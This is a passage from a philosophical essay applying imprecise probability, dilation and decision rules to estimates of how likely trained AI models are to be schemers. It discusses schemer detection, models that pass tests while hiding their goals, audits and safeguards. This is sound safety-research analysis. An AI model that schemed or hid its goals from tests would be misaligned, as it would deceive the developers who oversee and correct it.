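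Any such limit is a problem for a strict evidentialist, who thinks that evidence alone should determine our beliefs. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* makes this point about replacing the interval from 0 to 1 with a slightly narrower one. The evidence doesn't determine how much narrower it should be, so two people with the same evidence could reasonably choose different intervals.

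One could reply that the problem is strict evidentialism and not credal sets, since a person who uses a single measure can also respond slowly to evidence. Vallinder agrees that inertia isn't an objection to credal sets as such, but he thinks evidentialists who use them are worse off. A person with a single measure doesn't have to choose one that responds slowly, and even these slow measures would eventually approach the truth. The evidentialist's set has to include all of them, and however long we wait, some will have hardly changed.

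He is more sympathetic to a permissive view, which lets people choose a smaller set according to how cautious they are. He says that any view that avoids inertia has to go beyond the evidence, but some go much further than others. This seems right for scheming. We have been admitting a measure if SGD might produce goals in roughly the proportions it assigns. If "might" only means that nobody has proved otherwise, the set is close to vacuous and will remain so. We need a stricter standard of plausibility, even though the evidence doesn't fully determine it.

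### How can a count of goals be evidence?

Suppose someone examines the high-reward goals more carefully and finds that the count ratio *R* is 99 instead of 9. We could use this finding in two ways.

One option is to build a new credal set. In a density-ratio class, for example, we would replace the old baseline with one that gives schemer goals 99 percent of the total, and then admit every measure within a factor *k* of it. The theorems about dilation and belief inertia don't apply directly, because they concern what happens when members of a set condition on evidence, and here we replace the set instead. Whether the new interval matches the old one depends on how we build the new set.

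The other way is to treat the count as evidence and condition each member on it. Each member must then have assigned probabilities to the possible counts beforehand. That is already awkward if the count is a mathematical result, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth probability 1 from the start, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from it. The difficulty doesn't arise if the count is an empirical estimate, perhaps made by sampling settings of a network's parameters and checking what goals they produce.

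Each member also needs a view about what the count has to do with SGD. Suppose a member gives probability *w* to the hypothesis that SGD selects high-reward goals in proportion to the baseline measure. It gives the remaining probability to the hypothesis that SGD produces the four model classes equally often. Suppose also that the count is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Once the member has learned *R*, its probability of scheming is

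*w* × *R*/(1+*R*) + (1−*w*) × 1/4.

With *w* at 50 percent, this is 57.5 percent if *R* is 9 and 62 percent if *R* is 99. With *w* at 0, it is 25 percent for either value of *R*. If the set contains every value of *w*, the lower end of the interval therefore stays at 25 percent. Requiring *w* to be at least 20 percent raises the lower end, but only to 38 percent when *R* is 9 and 40 percent when *R* is 99. To raise it much further, we would need evidence that SGD selects goals in proportion to the baseline, and more counting can't provide that.

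### Raising the count ratio from 9 to 99

When the count only sets the baseline, we can use the earlier formulas to calculate how each set responds. The table also includes the Pari-Mutuel model, which limits only how much SGD can favor a set of goals.

| Set | Interval at *R* = 9 | Interval at *R* = 99 | Limit of the lower end as *R* grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio class, *k* = 9 | 50% to 99% | 92% to 99.9% | 100% |
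| Pari-Mutuel model, δ = 2 | 70% to 100% | 97% to 100% | 100% |
| Contamination class, ε = 20% | 72% to 92% | 79% to 99% | 80% |
| Even over goals, and even over the four classes | 25% to 90% | 25% to 99% | 25% |
| Vacuous set | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% |

The density-ratio class responds most strongly. At the lower end of its interval, the odds of scheming are *R*/*k*, so doubling the number of equally weighted schemer goals doubles those odds.

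In the contamination class, the unknown measure can put all of its 20 percent on non-schemer goals, however few of them there are, so the lower probability never reaches 80 percent. Raising *R* from 9 to 99 adds about seven percentage points to it, and raising *R* from 99 to 2¹⁰⁰ adds less than one.

With the two even measures, finding more schemer goals widens the interval by raising its upper end. The lower end stays where it is, because the measure that treats the classes evenly doesn't depend on how many goals each class contains. But if *R* turned out to be 1/9, the even spread over goals would give scheming 10 percent and the even spread over classes would still give it 25 percent, so the interval would be 10 to 25 percent. A count can therefore strongly reassure someone with this set, but it can't establish that scheming is more than 25 percent likely.

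More generally, if even one member of the set gives scheming the same probability regardless of the count, counting can't raise the lower probability above that value. Suppose we admit a measure that agrees with Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 percent, and we think SGD would disfavor schemers that strongly however many schemer goals there were. The lower probability is then at most 0.1 percent for every *R*.

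This affects Carlsmith's hazy argument, which combines a count of individual goals with agnosticism about classes. If we represent that agnosticism by admitting the even spread over classes as a full member of the set, the guaranteed 25 percent comes entirely from dividing models into four classes, and having 99 times as many schemer goals as other goals doesn't raise it. The count can raise it if every member gives some weight to the hypothesis that SGD selects in proportion to the count, but then we need a reason to exclude members that give this hypothesis no weight.

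A set that responds to the count isn't necessarily better. Suppose SGD produces schemers half the time. With *R* = 9 and *k* = 9, the interval starts at 50 percent, so it just includes the truth. If we then split every schemer goal into eleven more specific versions, as we split paperclips into steel and brass ones, *R* rises to 99 and the lower probability to 92 percent, although nothing about training has changed. To include the truth again, we would have to raise *k* to 99.

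Whether a larger count should raise the lower probability depends on whether *k* should stay the same. It should if the extra goals give SGD more ways to produce a schemer, each about as easy to reach as the old ones. If they are the old goals described more finely, *k* should rise with *R*, which would keep the lower probability at 50 percent.

### Counting trained models instead

Counting schemers among models that developers have actually trained would be more direct evidence. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley developed and Bradley defends, turns such a count into an interval. It is the general version of the coin model with a cap on stubbornness, and the cap usually goes by the letter *s*. If *h* of *n* models trained in the same way turn out to be schemers, the probability that the next one will be a schemer lies between

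*h*/(*n*+*s*) and (*h*+*s*)/(*n*+*s*).

Suppose developers train 18 models and find 3 schemers. With *s* = 2, the interval is 3/20 to 5/20, or 15 to 25 percent. It was 0 to 100 percent before they trained any.

This narrowing of an interval from 0 to 1 is consistent with Gong and Meng's theorem, even though each member conditioned separately, because the theorem requires the evidence to have a lower probability above 0. In the Dirichlet model, some members start with an expected share of schemers so low that finding even one has a probability as close to 0 as we like. When developers find three, those members' probabilities change a great deal, because the cap limits how much weight even an extreme prior can carry against the data.

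Bradley calls this state near-ignorance and distinguishes it from complete ignorance. The measures in the set differ as much as possible in the probability they give to the next model being a schemer, but they have other features in common. For example, the order of the results makes no difference to the probability that any of them assigns. None of them therefore gives a probability above one half to finding exactly one schemer among the next two models, whereas the vacuous set contains measures that give this outcome probability one.

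The drawback is that the analyst has to choose *s*. With *s* = 2, finding a schemer in the first model raises the lower probability from 0 to 33 percent, which seems too large a jump. With *s* = 10, it rises only to 9 percent, but the interval after 3 schemers in 18 models is still wide, at 11 to 46 percent. As with the coin, the choice matters less as the number of models grows.

Counting possible goals has no effect in this model, because its intervals don't depend on how finely we divide the categories. If 3 of 18 models are schemers, the interval is 15 to 25 percent whether we list one kind of schemer or twelve hundred. This protects the intervals from arbitrary choices of description, but it also means *R* can't change them.

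A more serious difficulty is that developers have to identify the schemers. Suppose they catch 3 schemers among the 18 models, and the other 15 pass every test but might be schemers that hide well. The true number of schemers is then anywhere from 3 to 18, and the interval becomes 15 to 100 percent. Training more models doesn't solve this. If developers catch 30 schemers in 180 models and still can't vouch for the rest, the interval is 16 to 100 percent, so the upper end stays where it was. If they could show that at most 3 of the 15 models that passed were schemers, the interval for the original sample would be 15 to 40 percent. Better detection would therefore lower the upper end more than a larger sample would.

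### Changing the rule for updating

We could also keep a very wide set and stop conditioning each member separately. One option is to drop the members that made the evidence too improbable, as in the audit example. Vallinder points out that under such a rule, the order in which we learn two facts can affect the result, and that we may end up with no members at all.

Under Dempster's rule, the upper probability of a claim given some evidence is the highest probability that any member assigns to the claim and the evidence together, divided by the highest probability that any member assigns to the evidence. These two values may come from different members.

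Gong and Meng illustrate this with an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. The world's best boxer is about to fight the world's best wrestler, and we have no idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events then tells us only that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won. Under Dempster's rule, the probability that the boxer won goes from the whole interval between 0 and 1 to exactly one half. Conditioning each probability measure in the set leaves the boxer's interval at 0 to 1 and widens the probability of heads from one half to that same interval.

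Suppose we know that a detector gives the right verdict 90 percent of the time, but we don't know how common schemers are or how the detector's error rate differs between schemers and non-schemers. Dempster's rule gives scheming a probability of exactly 90 percent if the verdict is "schemer" and 10 percent if it is "not a schemer". Conditioning each admissible measure separately gives probabilities ranging from 0 to 1 in both cases.

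The 90 percent figure does not take into account how common schemers are. If only one model in a thousand were a schemer and the detector were equally reliable for both kinds of model, fewer than 1 percent of its "schemer" verdicts would be correct. Our information does not rule this out. Dempster's rule also needs some precise information, such as the detector's reliability, to transfer to the claim. If we start with the vacuous set over both scheming and the verdict, the rule leaves the interval at 0 to 1.

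Another drawback appears in the three prisoners problem. One of three condemned prisoners, chosen at random, will receive parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A has won parole, the guard could have named either B or C, and we don't know how he would choose. Let δ be the probability that he would name B in that case. The probability that A has won parole is then δ/(1+δ), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

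Dempster's rule gives exactly one half, as if the guard were certain to name B whenever he had a choice. If he had named C, the rule would also have given one half, as if he were certain to name C, but he can't have both habits. A therefore knows in advance that the rule will raise his probability of parole from one third to one half, whatever the guard says.

This exposes him to a sure loss. Before the guard speaks, A will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if someone else gets parole, since he thinks that has a probability of two thirds. Afterward, he will pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he gets parole himself. He has then paid $1.05 for two tickets that together are always worth a dollar. Gong and Meng show that conditioning each member of the set never leads to a sure loss. Here it causes dilation instead, widening the interval for A's parole from exactly one third to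 a range of 0 to 50 percent, whichever prisoner the guard names.

The Geometric rule divides lowest probabilities where Dempster's rule divides highest ones. It can't narrow an interval from 0 to 1 either, and it gives prisoner A no chance of parole, whichever name he hears. An invented election poll shows how much the choice of rule matters. Some respondents name both their party and their preferred candidate, some only one, and some neither, so support for a candidate is between 30 and 70 percent. We then learn which party a voter belongs to.

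| Rule | Support for the candidate after learning the party |
|---|---|
| Condition each member | 17% to 83% |
| Dempster's rule | 29% to 71% |
| Geometric rule | 33% to 67% |

By symmetry, we would get the same intervals after learning that the voter belonged to the other party. The interval therefore widens under the first two rules and narrows under the third, whichever party we learn. Gong and Meng prove that, for any question with two possible answers, if both answers widen the interval under Dempster's rule, both narrow it under the Geometric rule, and the reverse is also true. Conditioning each member never gives a narrower interval than either of the other two rules.

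In their view, each rule adds its own assumption about how the evidence reached us. Dempster's answer about the boxer would make sense if the witness meant that the coin decided the fight, but not if the two outcomes just happened to match. Someone who uses Dempster's rule on a detector for schemers should likewise be able to explain why the detector's general reliability applies to this particular verdict.

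Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, keep every measure but add confidences about the measures, then confidences about those confidences, and so on. Evidence can change the higher-order confidences even if the range of first-order probabilities stays the same. They conjecture that if every level admits all possible measures, the highest levels approach a uniform distribution over the original set, and their simulations support this. They define "uniform" using the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give the same event.

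They think this gives us a natural starting point for statistical tests. For scheming, it brings back the choice we wanted to avoid, which is what to count as an outcome. This way of measuring distance treats all possible outcomes alike, so a distribution that is uniform under it gives each outcome the same probability on average. Scheming therefore starts at 75 percent if the outcomes are the sixteen goals and at 25 percent if they are the four model classes.

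Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin make a more modest proposal, which is to attach a weight to each measure without averaging the measures. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, we could still admit every probability of heads but have much more confidence in those between 48 and 52 percent. Vallinder considers this approach promising but says the details need much more work. We would have to decide what the initial weights are and how the weights should affect our choices.

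Kyburg's theory departs furthest from conditioning. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, the theory can avoid inertia because its intervals come from known frequencies, and an informative interval replaces the one from 0 to 1. Suppose we learn that 90 percent of the cards in a Tarot deck are Fools, and one card is about to be drawn. Even if we know nothing about how someone will select the card, Kyburg's theory gives a Fool a probability of 90 percent. An imprecise Bayesian would first have to assume that the selection was random. Kyburg's theory also lets us provisionally accept a frequency estimate from a sample once it is probable enough, and then ignore the remaining possibilities. The drawback is that we can't update by conditioning on each new fact, and have to reconsider all our evidence every time.

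The Tarot example has the same structure as the strict counting argument. We know that 90 percent of the high-reward goals lead to scheming, and we don't know how SGD selects among them. Kyburg's theory would seem to give scheming a probability of 90 percent, an inference Carlsmith hesitates to make. Kyburg might not allow it, because he excludes reference classes that depend on terms such as "logically possible", and a class of possible goals looks similar to those. If he did allow it, evidence that SGD avoids schemer goals would still override the 90 percent, just as learning that the dealer avoids Fools would override the figure from the deck.

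## What can be decided when the interval is wide?

A developer has to decide what to do about a model even if the probability of scheming could lie anywhere in a wide interval. Suppose a perfect safeguard costs 1 unit and undetected scheming would cost 100 (both figures are invented). If *p* is the probability of scheming, the expected loss without the safeguard is 100*p*, so the safeguard is worth its price whenever *p* is above 1 percent.

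If the interval runs from 50 to 99 percent, going without the safeguard has an expected loss of between 50 and 99. The safeguard is the better choice under every measure in the set, so the developer doesn't need to know which measure is right. If the interval runs from 0.5 to 50 percent, the expected loss is between 0.5 and 50, and the better choice depends on which measure is used.

### Four decision rules

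With a single measure, the standard advice is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several ways of extending this advice to a credal set. Four of them matter here:

- Interval dominance, which Benétreau-Dupin applied to hypotheses about the universe, rejects an option if even its lowest expected loss is above the highest expected loss of some other option.
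- Maximality rejects an option if some other option has a lower expected loss under every measure.
- E-admissibility permits an option only if at least one measure gives it the lowest expected loss of all.
- The worst-case rule, known as Γ-maximin, chooses the option whose highest expected loss is smallest.

Troffaes first removes any option that does no better than another option in any possible case. He also assumes that the choice of option doesn't affect which case is true. That assumption seems reasonable for a safeguard that developers add after training, but a change to the training process might make scheming more or less likely.

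When the developer can only buy the safeguard or go without it, and the interval is 0.5 to 50 percent, the first three rules permit either choice. The worst-case rule requires the safeguard, because buying it means a loss of 1, while the expected loss without it could be as high as 50. To see how the other rules differ, we can add two options: a monitor that costs 0.8 and stops 70 percent of schemers, and a token review that costs 0.4 and stops one schemer in 200.

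| Option | Expected loss | Range | Which rules permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | 1 | 1 | All four |
| No precaution | 100*p* | 0.5 to 50 | All except the worst-case rule |
| Monitor | 0.8 + 30*p* | 0.95 to 15.8 | Interval dominance and maximality |
| Token review | 0.4 + 99.5*p* | 0.90 to 50.15 | Interval dominance only |

The token review is better than no precaution only if *p* is above 80 percent, and no measure in the set puts it that high. Maximality therefore rules out the token review. Interval dominance doesn't, because it compares the two options' ranges without evaluating both under the same measure.

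The monitor beats the safeguard if *p* is below about 0.7 percent, and it beats taking no precaution if *p* is above about 1.1 percent. No single alternative beats the monitor under every measure, so it is permissible under maximality. It is not permissible under E-admissibility, because it is never the best of the four options. Taking no precaution is best if *p* is below 1 percent, and the safeguard is best if *p* is above 1 percent.

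There is a good argument for siding with E-admissibility about the monitor. If the developer chose at random, buying the safeguard with probability 0.7 and otherwise doing nothing, the expected loss would be 0.7 + 30*p*, which is 0.1 less than the monitor's under every measure. Troffaes makes the same point with a coin example and shows that maximality and E-admissibility agree once we allow such random mixtures.

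The worst-case rule can choose an option that doesn't have the highest expected value under any admissible measure. In Troffaes's example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 percent, and the options include several bets and a guaranteed payment of 2.35. The rule chooses the guaranteed payment because it has the best worst case. But for every probability of heads in the range, at least one bet has a higher expected value.

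With the first three rules, excluding measures can only shrink the list of permitted options. The worst-case rule usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance, but its choice about the safeguard depends only on the upper end of the interval. Someone using this rule with an interval from 0.5 to 50 percent would pay up to 50 for the safeguard, the same as someone who was sure the probability was 50 percent. With the vacuous set, someone using the rule would pay up to 100.

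### Where the interval lies

A probability interval settles the choice if it excludes the decision threshold, which here is the safeguard's price divided by the loss from undetected scheming. A wide interval can therefore settle the choice when a narrow one doesn't. The interval from 2 to 98 percent lies entirely above the threshold, while the interval from 0.5 to 2 percent contains it.

A decision can therefore be robust even when the claim that a model is probably a schemer is not. With a count ratio of 9, that claim holds throughout the density-ratio class only if *k* is below 9, while the safeguard is worth adopting under every measure as long as *k* is below 891. These limits correspond to about 3 bits of selection against schemers for the claim and almost 10 for the decision.

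With a loss of 100 units from undetected scheming, Carlsmith's estimate of 25 percent justifies the safeguard, and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 percent does not. If the loss were 10,000 units, the threshold would be 0.01 percent and both estimates would justify it. The difference between the estimates matters only for safeguards that cost between a thousandth and a quarter of the loss they prevent. It would help to know which estimate is closer to the truth for those safeguards, but for cheaper ones the developer would do better to find out whether the safeguard works.

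### Refusing a sure gain

Elga argues that no acceptable rule tells people with imprecise credences how to act. He imagines someone who cares only about money and knows in advance that they will be offered two bets in quick succession. The bets can be about whether a model is a schemer. Bet A loses $10 if it is and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if it is and loses $10 if it isn't. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5.

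If the probability of scheming is between 10 and 80 percent, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B has one between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility therefore permit someone to refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B when it is offered. Refusing both leaves them with nothing, while accepting both would have guaranteed them $5. Nobody with a single probability measure would refuse both, because refusing A requires a probability of scheming of at least 60 percent and refusing B requires a probability of at most 40 percent.

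One of several responses Elga considers is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, which is 45 percent. But this sets an exact price of $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if the model is a schemer. If the evidence is too unspecific to support a probability of 45 percent, it seems too unspecific to support that price.

Another response is that refusing Bet A narrows the interval to between 60 and 80 percent, which makes Bet B attractive. Elga replies that our choices would then change our beliefs without any new evidence. For example, someone unsure about the weather would become confident of rain by putting on a poncho.

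A third proposal is that someone who refuses Bet A should plan to accept Bet B. Elga compares a case in which Sally has already refused A with one in which she is offered only B. B's possible payoffs and Sally's beliefs are the same in both cases, and she cares only about money. He concludes that rationality can't require her to accept B in one case and leave her free to refuse it in the other.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) acknowledges that the argument fails against the worst-case rule. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 1. Someone who uses the rule and looks ahead will see that after accepting A she would accept B, because B would turn a possible loss of $10 into a certain gain of $5. After refusing A she would refuse B and end up with nothing. So she accepts both. Elga credits Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. Chandler, in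 *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga has not established his conclusion.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend the more permissive rules, arguing that Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets as long as it doesn't require refusal. They add that if Elga's argument worked, a similar one would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which is hard to believe.

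I find Elga's case uncomfortable for the permissive rules, because the person can foresee the loss. Developers could face a version of it. Suppose releasing a model gains 15 if it is honest and loses 10 if it is a schemer, while a containment program loses 10 if the model is honest and gains 15 if it is a schemer. A developer who takes the two decisions separately could reject the release because the model might be a schemer, then reject the containment program because the model might be honest, even though doing both would have guaranteed a gain of 5.

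If the developer compares whole plans, maximality rules out doing neither, because doing both is better under every measure. Elga would ask why anyone should stick to a plan once part of it is over. That is a fair question about Sally, but an organization can approve both budgets in one decision or sign a contract that penalizes backing out.

### When free evidence looks harmful

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single measure never lowers her expected payoff by looking at free evidence before she decides. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the proof as a comparison between two averages. Without the evidence, she picks the option with the best average over the possible results. With it, she can pick the best option for each result, and

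average of the best values ≥ best of the average values.

Suppose one urn contains only black marbles and another only white ones. A fair coin selects an urn, and a gambler can take a bet that wins 3 if she draws black and loses 1 if she draws white. Taking the bet without knowing which urn was selected has an expected value of 1. If she learns which urn it is first, she can decline the bet when the marbles are white, which raises the expected value to 1.5.

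Evidence is free in Good's sense only if getting it requires no sacrifice and doesn't change how good the outcomes are. The end of a novel, revealed by a friend, is not free evidence, because knowing it can make the novel less enjoyable to read.

Bradley and Steele then change the urns. There are still ten black and ten white marbles, ten in each urn, but we don't know how they are distributed. Before we learn which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1. Afterward, the probability dilates to the interval from 0 to 1, whichever urn it is. Someone who uses the worst-case rule will then refuse the bet, because its expected value could be −1. She can foresee that she will get 0 if she learns the urn and an expected value of 1 if she doesn't, so she would pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning it.

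Good's theorem still holds for each measure in the set, provided the later choice follows that measure. But after learning the urn, she chooses by the measure that is worst for the bet, and her choice may be a bad one under the others.

Bradley and Steele see this as a conflict between three claims: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise credences can be rational, and every plausible decision rule for them sometimes permits such payments. They favor a rule that permits any option that no other option dominates, and they prove that it never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows this. That is better than the worst-case rule, but someone who thinks such payments are always irrational will want the rule to forbid them.

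Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, ask whether we could ignore evidence we already have. They imagine a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighborhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address.

Suppose a patient has either flu or tuberculosis, the probability of tuberculosis is 1/3, and a wrong diagnosis counts as a loss of 1. A doctor who ignores the patient's address and diagnoses flu has an expected loss of 1/3. If the doctor instead conditions every measure on the address, the probability of tuberculosis ranges from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule, the doctor then chooses a diagnosis by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set of measures allows every possible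 connection between address and disease, ignoring the address gives the lowest worst-case expected loss of any policy the doctor could have adopted in advance.

The worst-case rule can be used globally, to pick a policy before the observation, or locally, starting again after it. Only the local use makes people pay to remain ignorant. Under the global use, the doctor can look at the address, because looking does no harm if it doesn't affect the treatment.

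### Could dilation justify declining a safety test?

In the audit example from the discussion of dilation, the probability of scheming was exactly 50 percent before the audit, between 34 and 52 percent after a pass, and between 9 and 98 percent after a failure. If the safeguard costs 1, the developer should buy it in every case, so the widening is harmless and the audit is useless for this decision.

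Dilation matters only if the threshold lies within the widened interval. Suppose the safeguard costs 60, so it is worth buying if scheming is more than 60 percent likely. Before the audit, the developer goes without it and accepts an expected loss of 50. Under the worst-case rule, the developer still goes without it after a pass but buys it after a failure.

Let *f* be the fraction of schemers that fail the audit and *g* the fraction of non-schemers that fail. Buying the safeguard only after a failure has an expected loss of

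50 − 20*f* + 30*g*.

Here *f* is between 1 and 50 percent and *g* is between 1 and 10 percent, so the expected loss is between 40.3 and 52.8. The worst case occurs if the audit catches hardly any schemers and the developer keeps using an expensive safeguard on honest models. A developer who applies the worst-case rule at each step would therefore accept up to 2.8 in additional loss to avoid the audit.

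This is a poor reason to decline a safety test. A developer who uses the rule globally could run the audit and commit to ignoring the result, which keeps the expected loss at 50 under every measure. Ignoring a failed audit is reckless under some measures, since acting on the result could reduce the expected loss by as much as 9.7.

Grünwald and Halpern mention another criterion, minimax regret, that accounts for these missed savings. A plan's regret under a measure is its expected loss minus that of the best plan under the same measure. Ignoring the audit has a regret of up to 9.7, while acting on it has a regret of at most 2.8. By this criterion, the developer should run the audit and act on it.

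The case for ignoring the result also depends on our knowing little about the audit. Grünwald and Halpern warn that ignoring evidence is generally unreasonable once we know more about how it relates to the question. In our example, it is enough to know that schemers fail at least five percentage points more often than non-schemers. The expected loss from acting on the audit is then at most 50, and every measure gives scheming a probability of at least 60 percent after a failure.

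The result also assumes that the loss from a mistake doesn't depend on what we observed. That may be false for a developer. Releasing a schemer after it failed an audit would probably lead to more blame, and perhaps more legal liability, than releasing an untested one. This could tempt a developer to avoid testing even if it used a single probability measure, but avoiding tests for this reason would protect the developer and not the public.

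Real audits may not be worth doing for ordinary reasons, such as delays or the risk of teaching models to recognize tests. A developer with a precise probability could give the same reasons.

### Does imprecision permit too much?

Jon Williamson also objects that imprecise probabilities lead to paralysis in decision-making. Anthony DiGiovanni has defended the unawareness argument, whose conclusion is an even more extreme form of this paralysis. According to the argument, there is "no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action over another" because our actions have many consequences that we haven't thought of. A reader who shared Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum rejects the argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities.

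The argument might apply to the safeguard. With an interval from 50 to 99 percent, the safeguard was better than no precaution by between 49 and 98 units. Suppose it could also have unforeseen effects worth anything from −60 to 60 units, perhaps by delaying a useful model or helping a less careful competitor. Its total advantage then ranges from −11 to 158 units, and neither option is better under every measure. The safeguard was better under every measure only when these effects were left out or assumed to be small.

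One objection is that this leaves too many choices open. If unforeseen effects can cancel an advantage of 49 units, they can presumably cancel the advantage of almost any precaution, and maximality would permit a developer to do nothing about a model that is almost certainly a schemer. One reply is that the argument concerns only impartial altruistic reasons, so a developer could still have a duty to the people who will use the model, or a legal obligation to test it. But that reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which policy is best for the world.

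I think the objection shows that we need evidence for a wide set as well as for a narrow one. When we choose a range from −60 to 60, we assume something about how large the unforeseen effects could be, just as we assume something about SGD when we choose a value of *k*. If we can't defend any range, we can learn little from the permissive rules about the total consequences of a choice, and we may have to use a worst-case rule or a best guess despite their faults.

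When a decision depends only on scheming, the developer can sometimes make it without learning more about the AI's goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small improvement breaks a tie between equally good options but may not make one of two incomparable options better than the other. With an interval from 0.5 to 50 percent, reducing the safeguard's burden from 1 to 0.9 still leaves it better under some measures and worse under others. Reducing the burden below 0.5 makes the safeguard better under every measure, and engineers may find that easier than narrowing the interval.
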